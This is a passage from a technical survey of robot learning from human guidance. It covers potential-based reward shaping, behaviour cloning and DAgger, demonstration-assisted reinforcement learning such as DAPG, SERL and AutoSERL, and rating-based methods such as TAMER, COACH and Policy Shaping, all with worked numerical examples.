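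Discounting does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the teacher gives the memory-card robot a bonus of 0.3 as a hint for every move to the right and nothing for a move to the left. If the robot alternates between the two for a full 100-step episode, its bonuses are worth about 4.8 after discounting, while inserting the card is worth at most 1.

### Potential-based reward

Designers can avoid this by making the robot pay back the bonus when it loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do it exactly. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the card is to the slot. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

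F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. To see why, suppose the robot goes from A to B to C and back to A, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6. Without discounting (γ = 1), F gives it 3, then 3, then −6, which add up to zero, so the robot earns no extra reward by repeating the loop.

With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way:

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(A) − Φ(C)] = γ³Φ(A) − Φ(A)

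Φ(B) and Φ(C) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As the robot carries on, the power of γ in the first remaining term grows and that term shrinks towards zero. The total approaches −Φ(A), regardless of the route. Every action available in a state therefore loses the same amount:

Q with F added = Q − Φ(s)

If the card's position has a potential of 0.2, accurate values of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.2, so left is still better by 0.1. When episodes end, as they do on most robots, the designer should set the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise, the robot's total reward includes a leftover term that depends on where it stopped.

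Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless.)

Since the best policy stays the same, the benefit has to come from learning it sooner. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which would leave the learner almost nothing to discover, so designers try to approximate it. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so they estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. They used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

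This kind of reward is closely related to advice in the value function. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values are raised by the potentials. Both methods give the learner an initial bias that experience can correct.

### Why ratings do not fit the formula

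Human ratings need not have this form. Without discounting, they would have to add up to zero around every loop, so a teacher who praises each approach to the slot would have to criticise each retreat by the same amount. A teacher who says "good" when the card gets closer and otherwise stays silent recreates the bicycle problem. Ratings also depend on the action and the teacher's mood, whereas a potential depends only on the state.

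Researchers have tried to convert ratings into potentials. In their 2010 comparison, Knox and Stone used the highest predicted rating in each state as that state's potential, and this influenced learning less than any of the other seven methods. They suggest that ratings show which action is better in a given state but reveal little about which states are better. Alternatively, the teachers may have adapted their ratings to TAMER, which did not use information about states.

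In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential for each state and action during training, starting from zero. They argued that this would leave the optimal policy unchanged. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in the proof. The terms cancel as before except for the current potential, which by then is no longer zero and can differ between actions. They confirmed the problem in a grid of four squares with a teacher who rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner never settled on the best route, even with extra exploration. Correcting the formula fixed this, but the learner was then slower with good advice than with none.

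Behboudian and colleagues' solution leaves the reward unchanged. Their learner estimates the long-term value of following the teacher separately from the value of the task, adds the two when choosing an action, and reduces the teacher's weight to zero over a set number of episodes. It found the best route despite the bad teacher, and learned faster than an unaided learner when the advice was good. In the four-square grid, reducing the weight over 5 episodes worked best with bad advice, and over 50 with good advice. Someone setting up a real robot would have to choose the number of episodes without knowing how good the teacher was.

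### Using advice once or keeping it

A program can use a piece of advice and discard it, or store it in a model of the teacher. The function H becomes such a model when the program fits it to past ratings to predict how the teacher would rate a new situation. Bignold and colleagues recommend storing advice when it is hard to obtain, applies to many states or arrives a little at a time. Discarding it makes sense when it concerns only the present moment, or when asking again is easier than storing it.

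The teacher's time is usually the scarcest resource in training a physical robot. A robot that doesn't store advice needs someone to say "right" every time it stalls to the left of the slot. A stored model of the advice can repeat the suggestion when the teacher is absent and extend it to positions the teacher never saw. Rules extend advice further, since one sentence such as "if the card is left of the slot, move right" covers many positions, but the teacher has to know which conditions matter and how the robot measures them.

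Storing advice also preserves mistakes, whereas a wrong suggestion that the program uses once and discards causes only one bad move. If the model generalises too broadly, it may output "right" when the card is already to the right of the slot. Teachers' standards also tend to change during a session, so Knox and Stone suggest giving recent ratings more weight.

A robot that stores a model of its teacher needs a rule for choosing an action when that model and its own policy differ. It can follow the more confident of the two, measuring confidence as the gap in probability between the most likely action and the runner-up. If the robot's policy gives right 55% and left 45%, the gap is 10 points. If the teacher model gives right 90% and left 10%, the gap is 80 points, so the robot follows the teacher model. The Policy Shaping algorithm instead multiplies the two probabilities for each action.

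The two approaches also work together. Bignold and colleagues describe a household robot that learned early which actions would leave it unable to finish the task and stored this knowledge for the rest of training. It used its teacher's suggestions about the next action immediately, then discarded them.

### Signals without a fixed meaning

The discussion so far has assumed that the program can already interpret advice, for example by treating "right" as a direction and approval as 1. A programmer usually sets these meanings in advance. This is simple, but it takes expertise to set up for each new task, and teachers cannot use their own words or gestures.

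Najar and Chetouani describe three ways for a system to learn the meanings instead. The first is to learn from labelled examples, as one system did when it learned to distinguish approving from disapproving tones of voice before using them as rewards. This can work well, but people have to label a lot of data. The second is to learn from instructions paired with examples of the task, such as videos that online workers have described in writing. These descriptions are easier to collect than word-by-word labels, but somebody still has to perform the task.

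The remaining method is trial and error. The robot treats the signal as part of what it observes and learns which response earns reward. Branavan and colleagues (2009) used this method to interpret written instructions for operating computer software. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) used a person's ratings to teach a prosthetic arm what its user's muscle signals meant.

A robot that has already learned part of the task can also work out a signal from the situations in which it occurs. Najar and Chetouani give this formula for the probability that signal i means action a:

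Pr(a | i) = Σₛ π(s, a) Pr(s | i)

To interpret a teacher's signal, the method averages the robot's own policy over the states in which the teacher gave that signal. Suppose a teacher has waved equally often in three positions, where the robot's policy moves right with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.7, so the wave probably means "right". This makes the wave useful advice in the third position, where the robot would otherwise tend to go left.

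A robot may know neither the task nor what the teacher's words mean. In 2013, Grizou and colleagues gave a robot a list of possible tasks and a way to plan each one. The robot then looked for the combination of task and word meanings that best fitted everything the teacher had said. This search can end in a tie. For example, if a card belongs in either a left or a right slot, the teacher might say "bip" after every move right and "bop" after every move left. Either the right slot is correct and "bip" means good, or the left slot is correct and "bip" means bad. An action that is wrong in both tasks can break the tie. If the robot drops the card and hears "bop", then "bop" probably means bad, which would mean the card belongs on the right.

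Vision-language-action models are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. They can already interpret ordinary words to some extent, but robots may still need this kind of learning to interpret a personal gesture or a muscle signal.

Wrong advice is harder to handle when the robot also doesn't know what the teacher's signals mean. A robot that is only learning a vocabulary can treat the teacher's usage as correct by definition. If it is learning the task at the same time, it may hear "bip" after a bad move and have to decide whether the teacher made a mistake or the word means something else. Infrequent advice is also a problem, because several of the trial-and-error methods need an instruction at every step. Najar and colleagues (2020) addressed this by using the learner's own value updates to interpret occasional gestures, and tested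 the system in simulation with various rates of teacher error.

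## Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrating a task by remote control largely avoids the need to interpret a teacher's signals, because the recording is already in the form the robot's policy uses. A program can train a policy to copy the recorded commands or use them to give reinforcement learning a better start than random motion.

### Recording a demonstration

With remote control, the robot can repeat every recorded action, but the teacher loses the sense of touch. A person moving a three-dimensional mouse does not feel the card catch on the edge of the slot. Robots with more joints need more elaborate equipment. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar et al., 2017) used a virtual-reality headset and a glove that measured the wearer's finger positions to control a simulated hand with 24 joints.

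A teacher can also move the robot's arm by hand, which requires less practice. But the teacher's grip adds forces that will be absent when the robot works alone. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), Vecerik, Hester and colleagues avoided this by using two arms. The teacher guided one by the wrist while the other copied its movements and did the task. The researchers collected 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each in 10 to 15 minutes. Rajeswaran and colleagues considered this kind of manual guidance impractical for their many-jointed robot hand.

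Video is the easiest kind of demonstration to collect, but it leaves out the most information, including the commands and forces. One solution is to use the video only to judge the robot's attempts and let the robot find its own actions. Innovations Report's *Once is enough* describes RoboCLIP, a 2023 system of this kind that learns a task from a single video or a written description.

### Behaviour cloning

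Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as worked examples. Each example pairs a state s with the teacher's action a, and training adjusts the policy to make this loss as small as possible:

L(π) = −Σ ln π(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded pair. If the policy gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. For continuous motion, if the policy's bell-shaped distribution has a fixed width, minimising the loss means minimising the squared distance between the centre of the distribution and the teacher's action.

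Behavior cloning requires no reward and no exploration, so the robot cannot break anything during training. But the loss does not weight actions by how much they matter. When a robot inserts a card into a slot, a sideways error of 1 mm gets the same penalty in open air as at the mouth of the slot, where it jams the card.

### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains the policy on states the teacher visited, but the robot has to act in states that its own actions produce. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as the robot stays on familiar ground, and an attempt lasts T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere no demonstration covered, and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of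 wrong actions is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

The expected number of mistakes grows with the square of T. If the robot recovered after each mistake, the expected number would be only εT.

With a 1% chance of error at each step (ε = 0.01) and 100 steps (T = 100), the sum comes to 50.5 wrong actions. This is too high because it ignores the chance that the robot has already gone wrong before a given step. The correct expected number is about 37 in this worst case, where the robot never recovers, compared with one if it recovers each time. In both cases, the chance of a flawless attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the other 63% of attempts, a robot that never recovers keeps acting wrongly until the end, while one that recovers usually makes only one or two errors.

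The number of wrong actions can grow faster than the length of the task. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step attempt contains about 4.9 wrong actions on average in the worst case, and a 200-step attempt contains about 19.

### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to collect the teacher's answers in the states the robot actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed doing this repeatedly. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

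1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let that policy control the robot, and record the states it reaches. (The expert can control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy does not waste the whole attempt.)
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
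5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost over the expert is about uεT. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins the task, as when the robot snaps the card, u can be as large as T and DAgger loses its advantage. The two formulas also use different error rates. DAgger's ε measures mistakes in the states that the learner visits, where an error rate of 1% may be harder to reach than on the expert's path.

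One experiment compared behaviour cloning with DAgger in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. With behaviour cloning, extra laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles under the cloned policy. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data didn't show how to get away from one.

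DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. In the racing game, the expert had to supply about 1,000 steering values per lap. For the memory-card robot, a person would have to give six numbers ten times a second, without being able to feel what those numbers would do. The expert also has to remain available throughout training, and an unfinished policy has to control a real machine. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the person takes the controls when needed instead of labelling every state.

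### Whether compounding is inevitable

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do better than the classic analysis suggests. With the logarithmic loss given above, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger. The proof assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the network can represent the expert's policy, and that one policy serves for all steps. Under these assumptions, DAgger has no general advantage. Longer tasks bring more chances to go wrong, but they also provide more evidence, since every step of a demonstration tests the same policy.

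These assumptions fit robots poorly, because a policy with continuous actions never matches its teacher exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. For instance, an error of 0.1 mm that grew by 5% per step would reach 13 mm after 100 steps. According to the same paper, plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data cover a wide enough spread of states. In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues had similarly added small random movements to the joints during recording to make the policy less sensitive to drift.

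Many current robot policies predict a "chunk" of several actions at once. The usual explanation for the benefit, given by Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, is that chunking shortens the task. If the policy chooses ten actions at a time, a 100-step attempt contains only ten decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), however, attributes most of the benefit to basing the later actions in a chunk on an earlier observation, made before much error had built up. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into policies' actions and found that the errors did not reliably shrink, whether the robot finished its chunk or made a new plan. Goyal recommends training policies explicitly on deviations, which is also the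 reasoning behind DAgger.

### Starting from a cloned policy

Reinforcement learning also provides data about the robot's own mistakes, without an expert to label them. A cloned policy makes a good starting point even if it usually fails, because random variations on it stay close to sensible behaviour. But further practice can soon overwrite what it learned from the demonstrations. In a simulated hammering task, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations showed how to hit the nail, but the learner could not use that information until it had learned to grip the hammer reliably.

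Their method, DAPG, therefore keeps imitating during reinforcement learning. It changes the policy in the direction

g = Σ A(s, a) ∇ln π(a | s) + Σ w ∇ln π(a | s)

The first sum runs over the robot's own attempts and makes better-than-average actions more likely. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average. The second sum runs over the demonstrations and makes the teacher's actions more likely. Its weight w starts at a tenth of the largest advantage among the robot's recent actions, and that fraction shrinks by 5% per round. By round 52 the fraction is about 7% of its initial value, so the teacher has little influence on a policy that may by then be as good as the teacher.

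With 25 demonstrations per task, DAPG reached 90% success at moving a ball after 5.8 hours of simulated motion, at hammering after 6.1 hours and at opening a door after 4.7 hours. Without demonstrations, the learner never succeeded at these tasks under a sparse reward. With a more detailed, hand-designed reward, it needed 98, 50 and 16 hours respectively. DAPG's policies also worked better on objects of unfamiliar size and weight. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) then used the method to speed up learning on real robot hands.

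### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

An off-policy learner can treat a demonstration as ordinary experience, so a successful one gives it a reward to learn from before the robot has moved.

Vecerik and colleagues (2017) built their algorithm, DDPGfD, on this idea. It loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer and never deletes them. It samples transitions more often if the critic predicted them badly, and gives demonstrations extra priority. On a real arm that had to push a flexible plastic clip into a housing, DDPGfD learned faster from a sparse reward than the same learner did from a carefully designed reward without demonstrations. This result comes from only two runs. In early simulations, a simpler reward for getting close to the goal had failed because the robot pressed the plug against the outside of the socket and stayed there. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning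 with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) used demonstrations to make learning about ten times faster on simulated tasks such as block stacking.

In a shared buffer, the robot's own data gradually outnumber a small set of demonstrations. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with RLPD, a method that draws half of each training batch from earlier data and half from new practice. HIL-SERL later adopted the same scheme. The fixed split also helps when the earlier data are plentiful but mediocre. In simulated walking tasks, loading such data into the buffer without a fixed split helped at first but later hindered learning, probably because too little of each batch came from the learner's current behaviour.

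RLPD's critic is also trained on few bad actions, so it may give a very high score to an action unlike any in its data. The Q-learning update feeds that score into other estimates, which can then rise without limit. To prevent this, RLPD applies layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and caps the scores. Ball and colleagues tested this on three simulated hand tasks with only 22 human demonstrations. RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without the normalisation it made no progress on any task.

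*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, applied this method to a real arm. It combines RLPD with software for rewards, resets and gentle contact. With 20 demonstrations per task, the arm learned to insert a component into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to route a cable into a clip in 31. Learning to move an object between two bins took 105 minutes, because the robot also learned to move it back so that it could reset the task itself. All three policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. They succeeded ten times as often as behaviour cloning at the circuit board, five times as often with the cable and 1.7 times as often with the bins, even though behaviour cloning had five times as many demonstrations. A group at the University of Washington set up SERL for a different insertion task in under three hours, and its robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials after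 19 minutes of training.

### Correcting a cloned policy

Large cloned policies are awkward to train further by reinforcement learning. Ankile and colleagues worked with a humanoid robot whose arms, hands and head have 29 joints, and their policy predicted chunks amounting to 870 numbers. They froze this policy and trained a small second one to adjust each action:

a = a_base + a_res

A second policy adds a correction, called the residual, to the cloned policy's output. If the cloned policy outputs a movement of 10 degrees for a finger joint and the residual is −2 degrees, the joint moves by 8 degrees. The residual depends on both the observation and the cloned policy's output, and the critic scores the summed action. Limiting the size of the residual makes exploration safer by keeping it close to the demonstrated behaviour.

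Ankile and colleagues started with a policy cloned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, and chose the object it handled worst, a small woolly ball. The cloned policy put the ball in a box in 14% of attempts. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot motion, this rose to 64%. In a second task, passing a soft package from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts and 76 minutes of motion. The evaluators did not know which policy they were testing, so these figures are more trustworthy than most. But a person still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. Ankile and colleagues also warn that a residual cannot discover a fundamentally different strategy. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) combines residuals with human takeovers.

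### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the teacher's goal from demonstrations. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, and the robot then learns to maximise that reward. If the memory-card teacher always lines up both ends of the card before pressing, the inferred reward might favour alignment. That reward could remain useful with a different gripper, even though the recorded motions would be wrong. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every action optimal, so a method needs another criterion for choosing between candidates. It also usually has to solve a reinforcement learning problem to test each candidate, which takes a lot of time on a physical robot.

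### Learning from one demonstration

In 2017, DDPGfD learned a simulated clip insertion from a single demonstration. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) achieved single-demonstration learning with real arms in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, AutoSERL, adds automatic takeovers to SERL, whereas HIL-SERL relies on a human operator to take over.

The program uses the single demonstration in three ways. First, it adds the demonstration's transitions to the demonstration buffer, as in SERL. Second, it keeps the gripper close to the demonstrated path. At each step, it compares the gripper's position with a section of the path that slides forward over time. If the gripper is more than 2 cm away, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm of the nearest point, unless that would mean going backwards. Third, if the gripper makes almost no progress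 for 20 steps near the object, the planner moves it to a safe point and replays the demonstrated approach. The data from all these takeovers also go into the demonstration buffer. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten takeovers in an attempt, the program switches them off.

Besides the demonstration, AutoSERL needs someone to choose two recovery points on the path, set the distance thresholds and label the outcomes of attempts by hand. The demonstrated path also has to avoid obstacles, because the robot is pulled towards it. The recovery move matters most. When Liu and colleagues removed it but kept the guide rail, the robot did worse than with ordinary SERL, probably because the rail led it into places where it got stuck.

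With all these parts, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials on each of six tasks. The table compares it with the alternatives. SERL and HIL-SERL each had 20 demonstrations. SERL had the same practice time as AutoSERL, and HIL-SERL had a human operator.

| Task | AutoSERL's practice time | SERL's successes in the same time | Behaviour cloning's successes (demonstrations) | HIL-SERL's time to reach 50/50 |
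|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 min | 20/50 | 5/50 (20) | 6 min |
| Plug insertion | 8 min | 0/50 | 2/50 (20) | 8 min |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 min | 0/50 | 37/50 (10) | 48 min |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 min | 6/50 | 38/50 (10) | 60 min |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 min | 0/50 | 0/50 (10) | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 0/50 | 35/50 (1) | 45 min |

Behaviour cloning beat SERL on four of the six tasks, though only narrowly on plug insertion, so adding reinforcement learning to demonstrations does not guarantee better results when training time is short. The robot started every attempt from the same position, with the target in the same place, which suits a method that pulls the robot towards one fixed path. Liu and colleagues did vary the starting position by up to 3 cm in the plug task, and AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL, but the socket did not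 move.

A retest of AutoSERL by another group produced weaker results. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard. It succeeded in 74% of trials on average, with a human intervention rate of 14% during training. HIL-SERL reached 84%, with an intervention rate of 54%. On USB insertion, a task from the original study, AutoSERL succeeded in 88% of trials. Lin and colleagues were testing a rival system of their own, and most of their tasks were new, so this is not a failed replication. The results suggest that one demonstration is enough when a rigid object approaches a fixed target, but is less reliable when the object can deform or the attempt can fail in many ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single path contains too little information to recover from very diverse failures.

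Other systems use a single demonstration differently. Papagiannis and Johns (2024) had a robot practise returning to the demonstrated path from nearby positions, then trained an imitation policy on the data it collected. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method hung the clothes hanger in 42 of 50 trials but never inserted the USB plug. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) penalises the policy only for actions far from the demonstrated ones, and uses no guide rail.

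### The teacher as a ceiling

Pure imitation does not train a policy to improve on its teacher, since the loss is lowest when the policy behaves exactly as the teacher did. A robot trained on a hesitant operator's demonstrations therefore learns to hesitate too, and more demonstrations from the same operator make the imitation more accurate but no faster.

Robots that also learn from reward can outperform their demonstrations. Vecerik and colleagues' simulated arm usually inserted objects in a half to a quarter of the steps that the demonstrations took, and it beat the version trained without demonstrations even on a task for which the demonstrations were poor. SERL's policies were up to three times as fast as their human teachers. In the AutoSERL plug task, a deliberately inefficient demonstration took 99 steps, and the policy trained from it took 54. However, Ankile and colleagues found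 that policies trained without a cloned base became faster but too aggressive to use on a real robot.

Skilled teachers rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from them. Teachers can start some demonstrations from bad positions, such as with the card already tilted, but they have to guess which mistakes the robot will make.

People cannot demonstrate some tasks with the equipment available. Rajeswaran and colleagues wanted a simulated hand to turn a pen between its fingers until it pointed in a given direction. People do this partly by touch, which the virtual-reality glove could not convey, and collecting good human demonstrations proved too difficult. The team instead trained a program on the task for many rounds, using a detailed reward, and recorded its performance as the demonstration. This recording was enough to test whether DAPG could learn the task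 from demonstrations, but making it required solving the task by reinforcement learning first.

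## Learning from ratings and comparisons

Evaluative feedback relies on a person's ability to judge a result, even one they could not produce. Someone who cannot make a robot hand turn a pen by remote control can still see whether the pen ended up pointing the right way. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an experiment in which Deep TAMER, a program that learns from people's ratings, even outperformed its trainers at the task it was learning.

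A rating of "good" could mean that the action was right, that it was better than usual, or that the robot now has a good chance of succeeding. Each interpretation leads to a different learning method.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested TAMER, the ratings-only method behind their later experiments, on the game Tetris and on the simulated car in the valley. Trainers pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these ratings, the program fits H(s, a), its model of the teacher. At every step, it does the following:

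1. Collect any rating that has arrived since the previous step.
2. Divide the credit for that rating among recent actions.
3. Adjust H to bring its prediction closer to the rating.
4. Take the action with the highest H in the current state.

If no rating has arrived, the program leaves H alone, because a silent teacher may simply have stopped paying attention.

The credit has to be divided because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. In the car task, the program chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so each rating arrived after the car had moved on. Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, and gave each action a share of the credit equal to the chance that the teacher was responding to it. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, the shares are:

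| When the action took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the rating | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.375 |

If H predicts 0.2 for the most recent of the three eligible actions and 0.4 for each of the other two, the combined prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.35. A rating of 1 is 0.65 higher, so the program raises all three predictions and raises the older two more.

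TAMER uses only the next rating and does not add up future ones. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's long-term effects. For instance, a teacher might approve when the robot backs away from the memory-card slot because this allows a straighter approach. Learning H is then ordinary supervised learning, and value does not have to spread backwards from a distant success. The program also needs no random exploration as long as the teacher knows which actions are good. Repeated disapproval lowers an action's H until it falls below that of another action, which the program then tries.

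In Tetris, human ratings gave TAMER a very fast start, but its final performance was far below that of the best programs. With nine trainers, it cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game, while an earlier learner had needed about 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but had learned almost nothing by game 100. Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Most stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program's play further.

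### Ratings as reward

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) shows why a reinforcement learner often fails when it maximises the sum of all future ratings, as it would with any other reward. People usually approve more than they disapprove, so the learner can often find a loop of actions with a positive total. If the episode ends at the goal, the ratings end too, and the learner collects a higher total by staying in the loop.

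If a robot is 19 steps from its goal and its teacher gives 1 for each step on the correct route, the whole route is worth 17.4 at γ = 0.99. Going round a loop elsewhere forever, at an average of 0.5 per step, is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. The robot therefore circles, like the simulated bicycle, even though the teacher rated each correct step twice as highly as the average step in the loop. With γ = 0, the robot compares only the next ratings, 1 and 0.5, and heads for the goal.

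Knox and Stone took models of the ratings given by 19 trainers of the simulated car and had a reinforcement learner maximise the predicted ratings. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. As γ increased, the learner collected more predicted approval and did worse at the task. The trainers had taught a program with γ = 0, so they might have rated differently if they had seen the new behaviour. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to train a learner live in a small maze at one of five values of γ. Success again fell as γ rose, and about 87% of these trainers created at least one loop with a positive total rating.

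Setting γ to 0 avoids the loops, but the teacher then has to approve or disapprove of individual moves and cannot just reward the robot for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone avoided the loops another way, by removing the end of the episode. When the learner reached the goal, it went straight back to the start and kept collecting ratings, so it could accumulate reward through repeated trips to the goal as well as by looping. The learner then generally performed well at every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, it also learned something about where the goal was, which could help it find a new route if the old one became blocked.

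However, this learner already knew the effect of every action in a maze of 30 squares and could update its estimates for every square many times per step. When Knox and Stone made it update mainly the squares near its current position, it performed worse, and the bias towards approval caused trouble again. Q-learning also concentrates its updates on places the learner has just visited, so a physical robot is likely to face this harder version of the problem.

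### COACH

TAMER allows for gradual changes in a teacher's standards, but otherwise treats a rating as a fixed property of an action in a given state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

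The dog's behaviour was actually preset. In its first two attempts, it either walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), avoided them but took a detour ("alright"), or took the best route ("good"). On the third attempt, every dog took the detour. The workers therefore all rated the same first step, but their average ratings differed:

| Dog's first two attempts | Average rating of the same step |
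|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The workers tended to approve of the step when it was an improvement and disapprove otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's ratings resemble the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three moves have Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the robot nearly always makes the worst move, V is about 0.2 and the middle move has an advantage of about 0.3. Once the robot nearly always makes the best move, V rises to about 0.8 and the middle move's advantage falls to about −0.3. The best move's advantage shrinks to zero as the robot adopts it, so a teacher can gradually stop praising it.

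Their algorithm, COACH, uses the teacher's rating f as its estimate of the advantage:

change in policy = α f ∇ln π(a | s)

This has the same form as the reinforcement learning part of DAPG, but the rating replaces the critic's estimate. Approval makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used its camera to choose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. The program applied each rating to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before it. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one case, the researcher taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. A stronger approval signal, which also applied to much earlier actions,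 then reinforced the whole route, and the robot afterwards drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned three of the five behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons, because it kept forgetting. In one test, many quick approvals taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball. Later the teacher pressed just once to approve of staying still. This rating was lower than TAMER had predicted, so the program reduced its prediction and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any approval makes an action more likely.

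The TurtleBot test had one expert teacher and did not measure success rates, so it shows that COACH can work on a physical robot but not how reliable it is. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including ratings that follow the advantage. The paper also proved that a modified, episodic version converges for all three.

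### Policy Shaping

COACH has no explicit way to allow for mistaken ratings. The Policy Shaping algorithm, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treats each rating as uncertain evidence about which action is best. If the teacher is right with probability C, and Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action, the probability that the action is optimal is

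C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. One net approval gives 0.8, and equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals give 0.5. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the result is always 0.5.

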